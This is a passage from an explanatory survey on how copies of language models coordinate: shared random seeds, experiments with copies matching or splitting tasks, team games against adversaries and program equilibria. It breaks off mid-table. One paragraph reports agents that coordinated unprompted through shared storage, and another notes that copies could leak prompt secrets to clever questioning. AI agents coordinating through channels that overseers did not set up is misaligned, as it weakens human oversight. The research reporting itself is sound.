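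GPT-5.6 Luna's success at splitting is harder to explain. In the simplest version, copies with identical prompts and separate draws differ at most half the time, so they can't score above 0. The most likely explanation is that the prompts let the copies tell themselves apart. Sinishaw and colleagues describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, although they also attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of a player index.

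Larger groups did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six copies into two teams, using only the open-weight models because of the cost. With two actions, every model beat Nash play in games that reward a team for reaching a target number of participants. In three of the other five types of game, eight of the eleven models scored below 0. With three actions, most models scored between −0.07 and −0.26 in nearly every type of game. Even Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in the two-action games, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 when the teams had to choose similar actions. Each team game had only eight or nine trials, so small differences between models mean little.

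### What a common seed would do to the score

The two-player score is the expected payoff if each copy drew its action independently from the stated probabilities. It would therefore not include any gain or loss from drawing the actions with a common seed.

Suppose two copies each answer "A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.5". In one game, each copy gets 1 point if their actions match. In another, each gets 1 point if their actions differ. The calculation gives each copy 0.5 points in both games, a score of 0. Now suppose the operator draws both actions with one random number between 0 and 1, choosing A if the number is below 0.5. The copies always match. If the operator reverses the order of the options for copy 2, so that it gets B when the number is below 0.5, they always differ.

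| How the operator draws the actions | Payoff each, matching game | Score | Payoff each, splitting game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate numbers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One number, same order of options | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One number, reversed order for copy 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The stated probabilities are the same in every row, so the published method would give 0 for each. An experimenter would have to sample the actions to see how the rows differ. Sinishaw and colleagues also ask each copy to name one intended action, and comparing these answers could reveal matches that don't show up in the stated probabilities.

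The gain from a shared seed also depends on how evenly the copies spread their probabilities. If both copies in a matching game put all their probability on A, they pick A whatever the random number, so a seed can't improve the result. In Battle of the Sexes, a seed could still make the result fairer, but the score wouldn't reflect this because it counts only the total payoff.

### Choosing the same thing

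*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured actual answers instead of stated probabilities. The study asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as another subject of the same kind, or for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people only 3.5%.

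The copies respond to the incentive to match or differ but keep much of their similarity. A higher temperature made them agree less often in every condition, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Asking a model to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random also helped it differ from its copies. Telling the copies that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on their answers on average.

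In these games, copies chose only once. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied copies that can try again after a clash. In their environment, DivvyBench, two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B see eight targets, such as coloured balls, and have ten steps to take them all. At each step, the copies choose a target simultaneously, without communicating. In the splitting version, a copy takes a target only if the other chooses a different one. In the matching version, the copies take a target only if both choose it. A mixed version contains both kinds of target. The prompts differ only in one line, which calls one copy Leader and the other Follower.

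| Reasoning method in the prompt | Splitting | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene and choose the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the other copy's choice and respond to it | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The figures are the percentage of episodes in which the copies took all eight targets. With plain reasoning, the copies tended to choose the same target, clash, revise their choices in the same way and clash again. Predicting the other copy was of limited help because the prediction comes from the same reasoning as the choice. The copies predicted each other's target with more than 90% accuracy when they had to choose the same one, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to choose different ones.

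Theory of Scene is a set of reasoning steps that Yuan and colleagues add to the prompt. Each copy works out whether a target needs one copy or both, and whether the roles already divide the work. It then orders the targets in a way the other copy can also derive, and takes the part of the list that its role implies. Like the numbered copies in Wei Dai's problem, these copies combine an index with a common rule.

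The copies need both the labels and the extra reasoning steps to split reliably. In a version with two copies collecting balls, copies that had the Leader and Follower labels but not the reasoning steps finished no splitting episodes at temperature 0. With the reasoning steps but identical descriptions, their success rate at splitting was 0.7%. Adding the labels "A0" and "A1" raised it to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Matching succeeded every time with or without a label.

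Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 didn't help copies with identical descriptions, which completed 12.7% of splitting episodes at the lower temperature and 11.3% at the higher. Yuan and colleagues prove that two independent draws from one distribution over eight targets differ with probability at most 7/8. The chance of taking all the targets in four steps without a clash is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.27. But the copies have ten steps, so they can clash six times and still finish. If they chose evenly at random among the remaining targets, they would finish in about 98% of episodes. Their low success rate therefore comes far more from repeatedly favouring the same target than from the limit on independent draws. A separate random number in each prompt might prevent many of these failures, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

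The same favouritism explains the good results at matching, because both copies tended to pick the target at the top of a shared list. When the experimenters reversed the list for one copy, success with plain reasoning fell from 96.7% to 0% on the matching task and rose from 40.7% to 94.7% on the splitting task. With Theory of Scene, which usually led both copies to sort the targets by name when their lists differed, matching still succeeded 93.3% of the time.

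### Failing to agree on a convention

Similar reasoning doesn't always lead two copies to the same convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points together, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or off as a free signal, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5.

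The light works perfectly if both players take "on" to mean cat, or if both take it to mean dog. Without an agreed meaning, they can still guarantee 5 points by removing the wall, which uses up 5 points but ensures a correct guess worth 10. If Bob relies on the light instead, he gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. When he reads the signal correctly with probability c, the average score is 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10, which exceeds 5 only if c is above 0.75.

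Most models overestimated their chances of being understood. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the pairs averaged well below 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, so two copies of it coordinated well, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, argued that "on" naturally meant dog. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Some smaller models did better by removing the wall.

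When Hayler and colleagues then told each player that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, performance got worse. The share of turns in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall as Alice fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it now always turned the light on. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog to about half the time. The copies seem to have become more confident that they shared a convention when they did not have one.

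As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose adding a short text to every prompt, telling players to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could just as well reverse. In the cat-and-dog game, this text led the models to remove the wall consistently and collect 5 points. It also reduced failures in six of the nine test games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made players too cautious to form a convention in games where they could have done so as they went along.

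A developer who controls both prompts can earn 10 points instead of 5 by writing "on means cat" in each. That is the highest payoff in the game, so a random number in both prompts could not improve on it.

### Agents that learn to use random numbers

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained small neural networks to use random numbers, rather than prompting a language model. All the agents on a team run the same network. The simplest task is the XOR game, in which two agents with two available actions must choose different ones.

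In one design, each agent draws its own random number between 0 and 1 at every step, and all the agents see all the numbers. Each agent ignores teammates whose numbers are lower than its own. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the task, and the agent with the lowest number takes all its teammates into account. Because they attend to different things, agents with the same weights can learn to take different actions.

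This method succeeded every time in the two-agent game. Ordinary methods with shared weights succeeded half the time if the agents sampled their actions and never if they always took their most probable action. With three agents and three actions, the new method's success rate was 1.0, and the ordinary methods' was 0.22 when the agents sampled. The same network stayed at 0.5 in the two-agent game when the step in which agents ignore lower-ranked teammates was removed or replaced with random noise, so randomness alone was not enough. A rival method in which agents act in a fixed order also reached 1.0, so the important part is giving the agents a ranking.

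These numbers are private draws, not a common seed, and the agents publish them to give themselves a temporary index, as in the random-name method that Zhang and colleagues analyse. If two agents each draw a string of k random bits, their strings differ with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one bit and about 0.999 for ten. Patil and colleagues prove that no way of using k bits each can give identical agents a better chance of solving the game.

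How well the trained agents performed in new situations depended on the task. In the XOR game, a network that learned the three-action version with two agents failed completely with three agents, and training did not converge with five agents and five actions, even when the reward gave extra guidance. In simulations where agents spread out over landmarks or collect food, however, a network trained with four agents worked well in teams of two to eight without retraining. In simulated battles modelled on the video game StarCraft, a modified network won 49.7% of the time in a harder scenario that it had not trained on. Without the step in which agents ignore lower-ranked teammates, it won none of those battles.

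### Copies that read the same random number

Language models sometimes treat a number in their prompt as a random draw without being asked to. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested what happens when several copies read the same number. Each group was four separate calls to one model, and each copy decided whether to participate in an activity. The loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction of the group that participated, so the group did best when about a third took part. If each of the four copies participated independently with probability 1/3, the average loss would be 0.056.

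The prompts contained an irrelevant subject line and, in most versions, a long random hexadecimal identifier called "agent_id". They included no instruction to randomize and no information about whether the identifiers were unique. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they divided the identifier by the largest possible value and participated if the result was below 1/3. For example, an identifier starting with 2 gives a result between 0.125 and 0.19, so the copy participates, while one starting with c gives at least 0.75, so it doesn't.

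| Identifier in the prompts | Average loss, GPT-6 Sol | Average loss, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One random identifier for all four copies | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Separate identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.385 | 0.368 |

With a separate random identifier or number for each copy, the losses were between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four copies had the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups were unanimous. If the copies had chosen independently at the observed rates, only 19% and 22% of groups would have been unanimous. The copies still participated at about the right rate over many groups, but in most groups either every copy participated or none did. Perfect agreement at a rate of 1/3 would give a loss of 0.222, worse than the loss of 0.111 if nobody ever participated.

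The identifiers created in the same millisecond were all different, but each began with its creation time. The copies therefore read nearly the same value, well below 1/3, and about 94% of them participated. They had derived a context seed from the date, though no one intended this.

In controls run by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol groups whose prompts were identical but contained no identifier were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent choices, so the agreement came mainly from the identifier. Renaming the identifier "record_id", which suggests a document's number rather than the copy's, weakened the effect. GPT-6 Sol groups were then unanimous 59% of the time, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently didn't remove the effect, since 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous.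 When each copy saw both its own identifier and a shared record number, it used its own identifier.

A third model, GPT-6 Luna, followed the identifier less closely, and only 33% of its groups were unanimous. But when each copy had its own number labelled "random_seed", all three models followed it in all 768 answers, participating if and only if the number was below 1/3.

The results suggest that copies can use a context seed without communicating or receiving a rule for it. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of identifiers, so copies of different models might also match this way. But an index didn't help without a rule for using it. With the identifiers 1, 2, 3 and 4, GPT-6 Sol's copies participated 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of the time. If only copy 1 had participated, the loss would have been 0.007, though the prompts didn't give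 the group size. Ezaki and colleagues used one main wording and groups of four, and they report that 21 of the 89 predictions they fixed in advance failed.

### Testing a seed that is meant to help

In that experiment, agreement hurt the group. A limited search of preprints turned up no other test that gives language-model copies a common random number, and none in which the number is supposed to help them match or, with an index, split a task. Such a test would need several controls:

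- Some copies should get no number, some a separate number each, and some a common one. Copies already agree far more often than chance, so comparing the common number with chance alone would exaggerate its benefit.
- The experimenter should record the actions that copies take, instead of calculating a payoff from the probabilities they state.
- The test should use many different numbers. A thousand pairs of copies that all read 0.639 show how the copies respond to one number, not how they would do on average.
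- The sampler seeds should be independent, or the experimenter should vary them separately, since two copies with the same prompt and sampler seed could match without using the number. Ezaki and colleagues left the sampler seeds unset.
- Some pairs should see the options in different orders, because copies may otherwise match by taking the first option.
- The prompts should make clear whether the other copies see the same number, and the experimenter should try more than one label for it.
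- The copies should have no other way to exchange information. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents a storage area that each prompt described as the agent's own. Two of the agents held complementary halves of a calculation. No prompt mentioned other agents, but some still solved the joint problem, and they did so only through the shared storage.

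Tests on splitting tasks should also compare the seed with an index and a fixed rule. Theory of Scene succeeded 99.3% of the time without a random number, so a seed could hardly raise the success rate in that environment. A test there would have to look for other benefits, such as each copy getting each role equally often.

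## Hidden shared randomness against an opponent

When copies with one goal face only chance, some fixed value of a shared seed always does at least as well as a random one. This stops being true against an opponent that tries to hurt the copies, because the opponent can learn a fixed plan and prepare for it. If each copy randomizes privately, the opponent can't predict the copies, but they can't predict each other either. To coordinate and stay unpredictable, the copies need shared randomness that the opponent can't see.

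### Two cafés

A small game by the economist Philipp Wichardt shows the problem. The LessWrong post *Cached correlated randomization* retells it with Alice, who has two copies that run the same code and each go to one of two cafés without communicating. The copies gain 5 if they meet, and lose 1 if Bob is at the café where they meet. Bob's payoff is the negative of theirs, so he can only try to pick the café where they meet.

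Suppose Bob knows the copies' rule but not the results of their random draws.

| The copies' rule | Chance that they meet | Chance that Bob is there too | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first café | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A separate fair coin for each copy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| One fair coin for both, hidden from Bob | 1 | 1/2 | 4.5 |

With separate coins, the copies meet half the time, which is worth 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 on average. Whichever café Bob chooses, both copies are there a quarter of the time, which lowers their average payoff by 0.25 to 2.25. With one hidden coin, the copies always meet and Bob guesses right half the time, so their average payoff is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

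Choosing other probabilities doesn't make private randomness better than not randomizing. If each copy goes to the first café with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, Bob goes there too and the copies average 4p² + 5(1 − p)², which is 3.29 when p is 0.9. This is an upward-opening parabola, so it is highest at one end of the range, p = 1, where the copies don't randomize and get 4. Giving the two copies different probabilities can't beat 4 either.

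The copies do better by using the shared coin than by always acting as if it had landed heads, even though they average 4.5 on either result. The averaging argument fails here because they average 4.5 only while Bob has to guess. If they always go to the "heads" café, Bob goes there too and they get 4.

The shared draw also has to pick each café with equal probability. Suppose two copies have the same prompt and the same sampler seed, and the model picks the first café with probability 0.9. The copies always meet, but Bob finds them 90% of the time, so their average payoff is 4.1.

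### Why the game has no Nash equilibrium

Treat Alice as one player who chooses a rule for both copies, and let r be the probability that Bob goes to the first café. If she sends both copies there, they average 5 − r. If she sends both to the second café, they average 4 + r. At least one of these averages is 4.5 or more. If the copies randomize separately, they sometimes end up in different cafés and get nothing, so they average less than the better of these two options. Alice's best reply to any strategy of Bob's is therefore to send both copies to one café for certain. Bob's best reply is to go to that café, but then Alice would do better to send both copies to the other one, where they would average 5 instead of 4. No pair of strategies is therefore a best reply on both sides, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

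John Nash proved that finite games have an equilibrium, but for games played in several steps, his result assumes that players never forget what they knew or did. Alice breaks this assumption because her second copy doesn't know what her first copy chose. Wichardt's *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (2008) gives an example showing that games with forgetful players may have no equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) retells the example as a football penalty. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if the two choices agree. The paper treats teams that can't communicate, and copies of one agent, as forgetful players of this kind. It also proves that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is computationally hard.

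An equilibrium reappears if each copy counts as a separate player. Suppose both copies and Bob all go to the first café. A copy that leaves alone gets 0 instead of 4, and Bob has no reason to leave. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this general type. The copies get 4 in this equilibrium, although they would get 5 if they both moved to the other café. The policy-level view evaluates one rule for all the copies, so that joint move counts as a possible deviation and the outcome isn't stable.

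### Storing random numbers before the copies separate

As a remedy, *Cached correlated randomization* proposes that an agent that expects to play such games generate a long list of random numbers and store it in memory. Copies made later all have the list, and they can go to the first café if the next number is even and to the second if it is odd. This is an equilibrium if Bob tosses a fair coin of his own to choose a café. The copies get 4.5 at either café, and Bob does equally well whichever café he picks.

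The post proposes this as an amendment to UDT1.1, a revision of updateless decision theory in which the copies follow a common rule but have no way to share a coin toss. The stored numbers become part of every copy's input, so an ordinary rule can refer to them. The post also says that nobody had specified how the theory should handle other players, so the amendment may not matter much.

In game theory, a player using a behavioural strategy makes a separate random draw at each decision, while a player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan in advance. The forgetful shooter has a mixed equilibrium strategy, which is to kick left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice otherwise. *Imperfect-Recall Games* excludes such strategies because a player who can carry out a plan drawn earlier has a form of memory. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*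 (2025) favours separate draws for the same reason. The objection makes sense for a player who can't remember, but it is weaker for copies of a language model because a developer can supply the memory by adding one line to each prompt.

The copies must also use the same entry on the list. If copy 1 reads the seventh number while copy 2 reads the eighth, their choices are independent and they average 2.25, which is worse than always using one café. If they read different entries with probability d, they average 4.5 − 2.25d, so the list beats a fixed café only if d is below 2/9, or about 22%. They also need a new number for each meeting, because if they keep using the first one, Bob can predict their café after seeing where they went once.

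### The cost of not sharing randomness

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, developed a general theory of a team that faces one adversary. The team members all get the same payoff, u, and the adversary wants u to be as low as possible. The members can agree on strategies beforehand, but they draw their actions independently. A team-maxmin strategy profile is a set of strategies x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each member, that achieves

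max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)),

where y is the adversary's strategy. In words, the members choose the independent strategies with the best guaranteed average payoff. In the café game, the team-maxmin profile sends both copies to the same café and guarantees 4.

Von Stengel and Koller proved that a team-maxmin profile always exists and always forms part of a Nash equilibrium in which each team member counts as a separate player. No other equilibrium gives the team more, because in any equilibrium the adversary minimizes the team's payoff given the team's strategies, and no set of independent strategies has a higher minimum payoff than the team-maxmin profile.

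The proof that the profile belongs to an equilibrium resembles the argument of Emmons and colleagues about the best common rule. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives a version that also covers games with infinitely many actions. Suppose that whatever the adversary did, some member could gain by changing its strategy alone. By the minimax theorem, there is then one change for each member such that the changes, made one at a time, raise the payoff on average against every strategy of the adversary. If every member shifts a small probability to its change, almost always at most one member's action changes, so the guaranteed payoff rises. This is impossible because the profile already had the highest guarantee.

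Iimura notes that the equilibrium protects the adversary only against members who change their strategies one at a time. If both copies could move to the other café together, Bob would lose by staying where he is.

Suppose an attacker targets one of two servers, and two copies must both guard the targeted server to stop the attack. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) works through the same game with pennies. If the copies independently guard server 1 with probabilities a and b, they stop an attack on server 1 with probability ab and an attack on server 2 with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The attacker picks the server with the lower probability, so the copies do best with a = b = 1/2, which stops the attack 1/4 of the time. If they follow a fixed plan, the attacker picks a server they aren't both guarding and always succeeds. If they share a coin flip hidden from the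 attacker, they can always guard the same server and stop the attack half the time.

The order of moves also matters. If the attacker has to commit to its probabilities first and the copies know them, both copies can guard the likelier target and succeed at least half the time without any randomness. Who reveals a strategy first makes no difference in ordinary two-player games of pure conflict, but it can when one side is a team without shared randomness. The two orders give values of 1/4 and 1/2 in the server game, and 4 and 4.5 in the café game. A hidden common seed closes the gap because the team then acts like a single player.

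In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) define the price of uncorrelation as the team's best guarantee with a hidden correlating device divided by its best guarantee without one. They prove that for t team members with m actions each, this ratio is at most mᵗ⁻¹ and can reach that bound. The ratio is 4.5/4 = 1.125 in the café game and 2 in the game with two servers and two copies, which is the maximum for two members with two actions each.

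The upper bound follows from replacing the best correlated plan with independent choices. The first member plays each of its actions as often as the plan does, and every other member picks evenly among the actions the plan ever gives it. Each combination of actions in the plan then still occurs with at least 1/mᵗ⁻¹ of its original probability, so if no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that share of its original guarantee. If three copies must all guard the right one of ten servers, they succeed 1/10 of the time with a common seed and 1/1,000 of the time with independent choices. This is a loss by a factor of 100, the most the bound allows.

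The bound depends on where the payoff scale starts. Basilico and colleagues put payoffs between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to every payoff in the game with two servers and two copies changes the ratio from 2 to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, although the game is strategically the same. A developer should therefore look at the actual payoffs as well as the ratio.

Agreeing on strategies in advance helps even without shared randomness. Basilico and colleagues show that the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium. The two-server game with three copies has such an equilibrium, in which two copies always guard server 1, the third always guards server 2, and the attacker always targets server 2. The copies never succeed, and no copy can change this alone.

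Sharing randomness also makes the best strategy easier to find. Linear programming finds the best correlated plan, although the number of joint actions grows quickly, and five copies with ten actions each have 100,000. Finding the best independent strategies is much harder, and Basilico and colleagues note that these may require irrational probabilities even with two team members. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals report in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that computing any exact Nash equilibrium of such a game belongs to a class of problems with no known fast algorithm, and they present a fast method for approximate ones.

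A shared seed can't replace communication when a team member learns something during the game. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes a correlation device, which only gives the members a joint plan, from a communication device, which also passes on what they observe. In the paper, a team member called a spy sees what the adversary does. Suppose copy 1 is the spy and sees Bob enter the first café before it chooses. If it could tell copy 2, both would go to the second café and get 5. With only a shared coin, copy 1 has to go to the first café whenever the coin picks it, even though Bob is there, because copy 2 will go there too. The average stays at 4.5.

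### Three copies that share randomness in pairs

In the examples so far, either all the copies shared a seed or none did. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) study the cases in between, where each source of randomness reaches only some team members. In their main example, three teammates and an opponent simultaneously choose heads or tails, and the team wins if all four match. This is the server game with a third copy. The opponent knows the team's strategy but not its random numbers.

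If all three teammates randomize privately, they win 1/8 of the time. If two share a source, those two always match and the team wins 1/4 of the time. If all three share one source, they win half the time. Brice and colleagues then ask what happens if each pair shares its own source, so every teammate sees two of the three random numbers.

A natural attempt is for each teammate to add its two numbers, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and say heads if the total is at most 1. Brice and colleagues put the team's chance of winning at 1/6, but it works out to 1/4. Everyone says heads if all three numbers are at most 1/2, which has probability 1/8, or if one number is above 1/2 and its sum with each of the others is at most 1, which also has probability 1/8. By symmetry, everyone says tails equally often. The team could win just as often by ignoring two of the sources.

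The best strategy uses a threshold, α. Each teammate says heads if both of its numbers are at least α, and tails otherwise. There are three possible results:

- If all three numbers are at least α, everyone says heads. The probability is (1 − α)³.
- If exactly one number is below α, the two teammates who see it say tails and the third says heads, so the team loses.
- If two or three numbers are below α, every teammate sees at least one of them, so everyone says tails. The probability is 3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 3α² − 2α³.

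The opponent will pick whichever side the team matches on less often, so the team should make the two probabilities equal. Setting (1 − α)³ = 3α² − 2α³ gives α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1, α ≈ 0.3473. The team then wins about 27.8% of the time whatever the opponent says. The teammates agree about 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% when only two of them share a source.

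To prove that no plan beats the threshold strategy, Brice and colleagues start from an arbitrary plan. For each value of the first random number, they plot a point whose coordinates are the probability that all three teammates say heads and the probability that all three say tails. The plan's overall result is an average of these points. By Carathéodory's theorem, that average lies in a triangle whose corners are three of the points. Some edge of the triangle contains a point that is at least as good in both respects, and any point on an edge is a mixture of two corners. Two values of the first number, with suitable probabilities, are therefore enough. Repeating the step for the other two numbers leaves a small set of equations, and a solver found that the threshold strategy is the best solution.

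The same method shows that in any game of this type, if the opponent has k actions, each shared source needs at most k values. When k = 1, the opponent has no choice, and a single value is enough by the averaging argument. A developer defending two servers with one common seed therefore needs only two seed values, and one defending ten servers needs at most ten.

For larger teams, Brice and colleagues found that most of the pairwise sources are useless.

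| Teammates | Private randomness | A separate source for each pair | One source for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.139 | 0.5 |

Four teammates should split into two pairs, each using its own source as a coin, and ignore the other four sources. Five should split into a pair and a group of three that uses the threshold strategy. Brice and colleagues conjecture that this pattern continues for all larger teams and have checked it for teams of up to seven. The best way to distribute sources in an arbitrary game is very hard to compute, but in this game one number shared with every copy does far better than many numbers that each reach two.

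### Keeping the seed from the opponent

A seed that the opponent can see does not help the team, as Brice and colleagues prove in a footnote. For each seed value, the team has an average payoff when the opponent knows the value and replies as well as it can. If the team always plays as if the value with the highest such payoff had come up, it does at least as well as it did with the seed. The averaging argument works again here because the opponent's reply to each value no longer depends on how often the other values come up.

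Copies that keep relying on a leaked seed can also do worse than if they had randomized privately. Suppose Bob learns the shared coin with probability L and the copies don't know whether he has. In the café game they average 4.5 − 0.5L, which never falls below the 4 they would get from a fixed café. In the game with two servers and two copies, they stop the attack with probability (1 − L)/2, which falls to zero if the attacker always knows the seed. Private randomness stops it 1/4 of the time, so the shared seed is better only if L is below 1/2.

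This matters for context seeds that copies compute from public text. Farina suggests that team members who can't meet beforehand could feed a common signal, such as a clock, into a random number generator. A commenter on *Cached correlated randomization* described computing pseudorandom numbers mentally from the date and thought this would be enough for such games. Both methods make the copies agree, but the opponent also has a clock and a calendar, so it can compute the same number if it knows the formula. The digits of pi and the name of the task have the same weakness.

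Copies of a widely available model shouldn't rely on the opponent not knowing their formula, because the opponent can give the same public text to the same model and see what it chooses. A different model may also be good enough. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for more than 90% of the identifiers in their prompts, so an opponent who could read an identifier could have predicted most choices with a rival company's model.

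Sampler seeds aren't automatically secret. If the operator keeps vLLM's default seed of 0, an opponent with the same weights, prompt, hardware and software version could run the model and learn the copies' random choices in advance. An operator who wants unpredictable copies should draw the sampler seed at random and keep it private.

Developers can still use public text if they combine it with a secret. A keyed hash function turns a secret key and a public message, such as "7 October, round 3", into a number that nobody without the key can feasibly predict. Copies that have the key and can run code all get the same number. As long as they all know which round it is, they can compute a new number each round without keeping their place in a stored list.

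The key or seed must stay secret in every copy's context. In the server game, all the copies have to guard the same server, so an attacker who can predict one of them only has to target the other server. A copy that reads messages from outsiders might reveal a number from its prompt if someone asks cleverly enough, but it can't reveal a sampler seed, because it never sees one. The developer could also keep the key in a separate program that gives each copy only its action for the current round, so that a copy could leak only that round's action.

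## Copies that can run each other's programs

Players with partly conflicting goals who all read the same seed can reach only averages of Nash payoffs, but they can reach many more outcomes if they can also run each other's programs before they act.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code and then outputs an action. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player can gain by switching programs alone. The players here are the clients who choose the programs, so this condition makes sense even if neither of two running copies can deviate without the other.

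### Programs that compare texts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each client gets 2 if both copies share their results and 1 if both keep them. If only one copy keeps its results, its client gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both clients submit the program "share if the other program's text is identical to this one, otherwise keep". Both copies share, and each client gets 2. If one client submits a different program instead, the other client's program keeps its results, so the client who switched gets at most 1.

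Tennenholtz's theorem determines which payoffs such programs can make stable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it for programs without shared randomness, leaving out programs that might never finish. A set of average payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that the players could produce it with strategies that they randomize independently.
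- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest average to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible:

min over s₋ᵢ of (max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ)),

where aᵢ is player i's action and s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' independent strategies.

The minimax payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1, because the other copy can always keep its results. Mutual sharing is therefore stable, but so are some lopsided arrangements. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first client averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. The first copy has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would bring its client only 1. In the server game, a copy's minimax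 payoff is 2, so it is stable for both copies to yield. This gives each client 6, compared with 5.25 in the best symmetric correlated equilibrium.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the equilibrium based on identical text fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. If one client adds a space, or writes "keep if the texts differ, otherwise share", both programs keep. Two copies of one model whose prompts differ only in the client's name would also fail the test for identical text.

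Other programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. This method tolerates differences in the programs' wording, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is much easier.

### Running the other program

If each copy's program runs the other's and copies its choice, the two programs keep starting each other and neither reaches an answer. Oesterheld's program avoids this loop by sharing with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. If both clients submit this program, the chain of simulations stops at each step with probability ε, so its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain shares, and every program above it copies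 that choice.

A client can't gain by submitting a less cooperative program. Suppose client 2's program keeps with probability q. Copy 1 then keeps with probability (1 − ε)q. Client 2 gains q, because keeping is worth 1 point more than sharing, and loses 2(1 − ε)q, because copy 1 shares less often. The loss exceeds the gain whenever ε is below 1/2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

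With three players, each program would have to run two others. If ε, the probability that a run stops at once, is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average, so the expected number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth. A run finishes only if it stops at once or both of its simulations finish, so its probability of finishing, h, satisfies h = 0.1 + 0.9h². The relevant solution is h = 1/9, so the program has an 8/9 probability of never producing an answer.

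### The game with one punisher

Each program could instead simulate one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma but fails in a game where one player has to punish the right player. In a version of that game with copies, copies 2 and 3 each choose either to share their results, which gives all three clients 3 points, or to keep them, which gives their own client 8. Copy 1 manages a server and can either do nothing or penalize client 2 or client 3 by moving 3 points' worth of server time from that client to the other. The payoffs below are for clients 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

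| | Copy 1 does nothing | Copy 1 penalizes client 2 |
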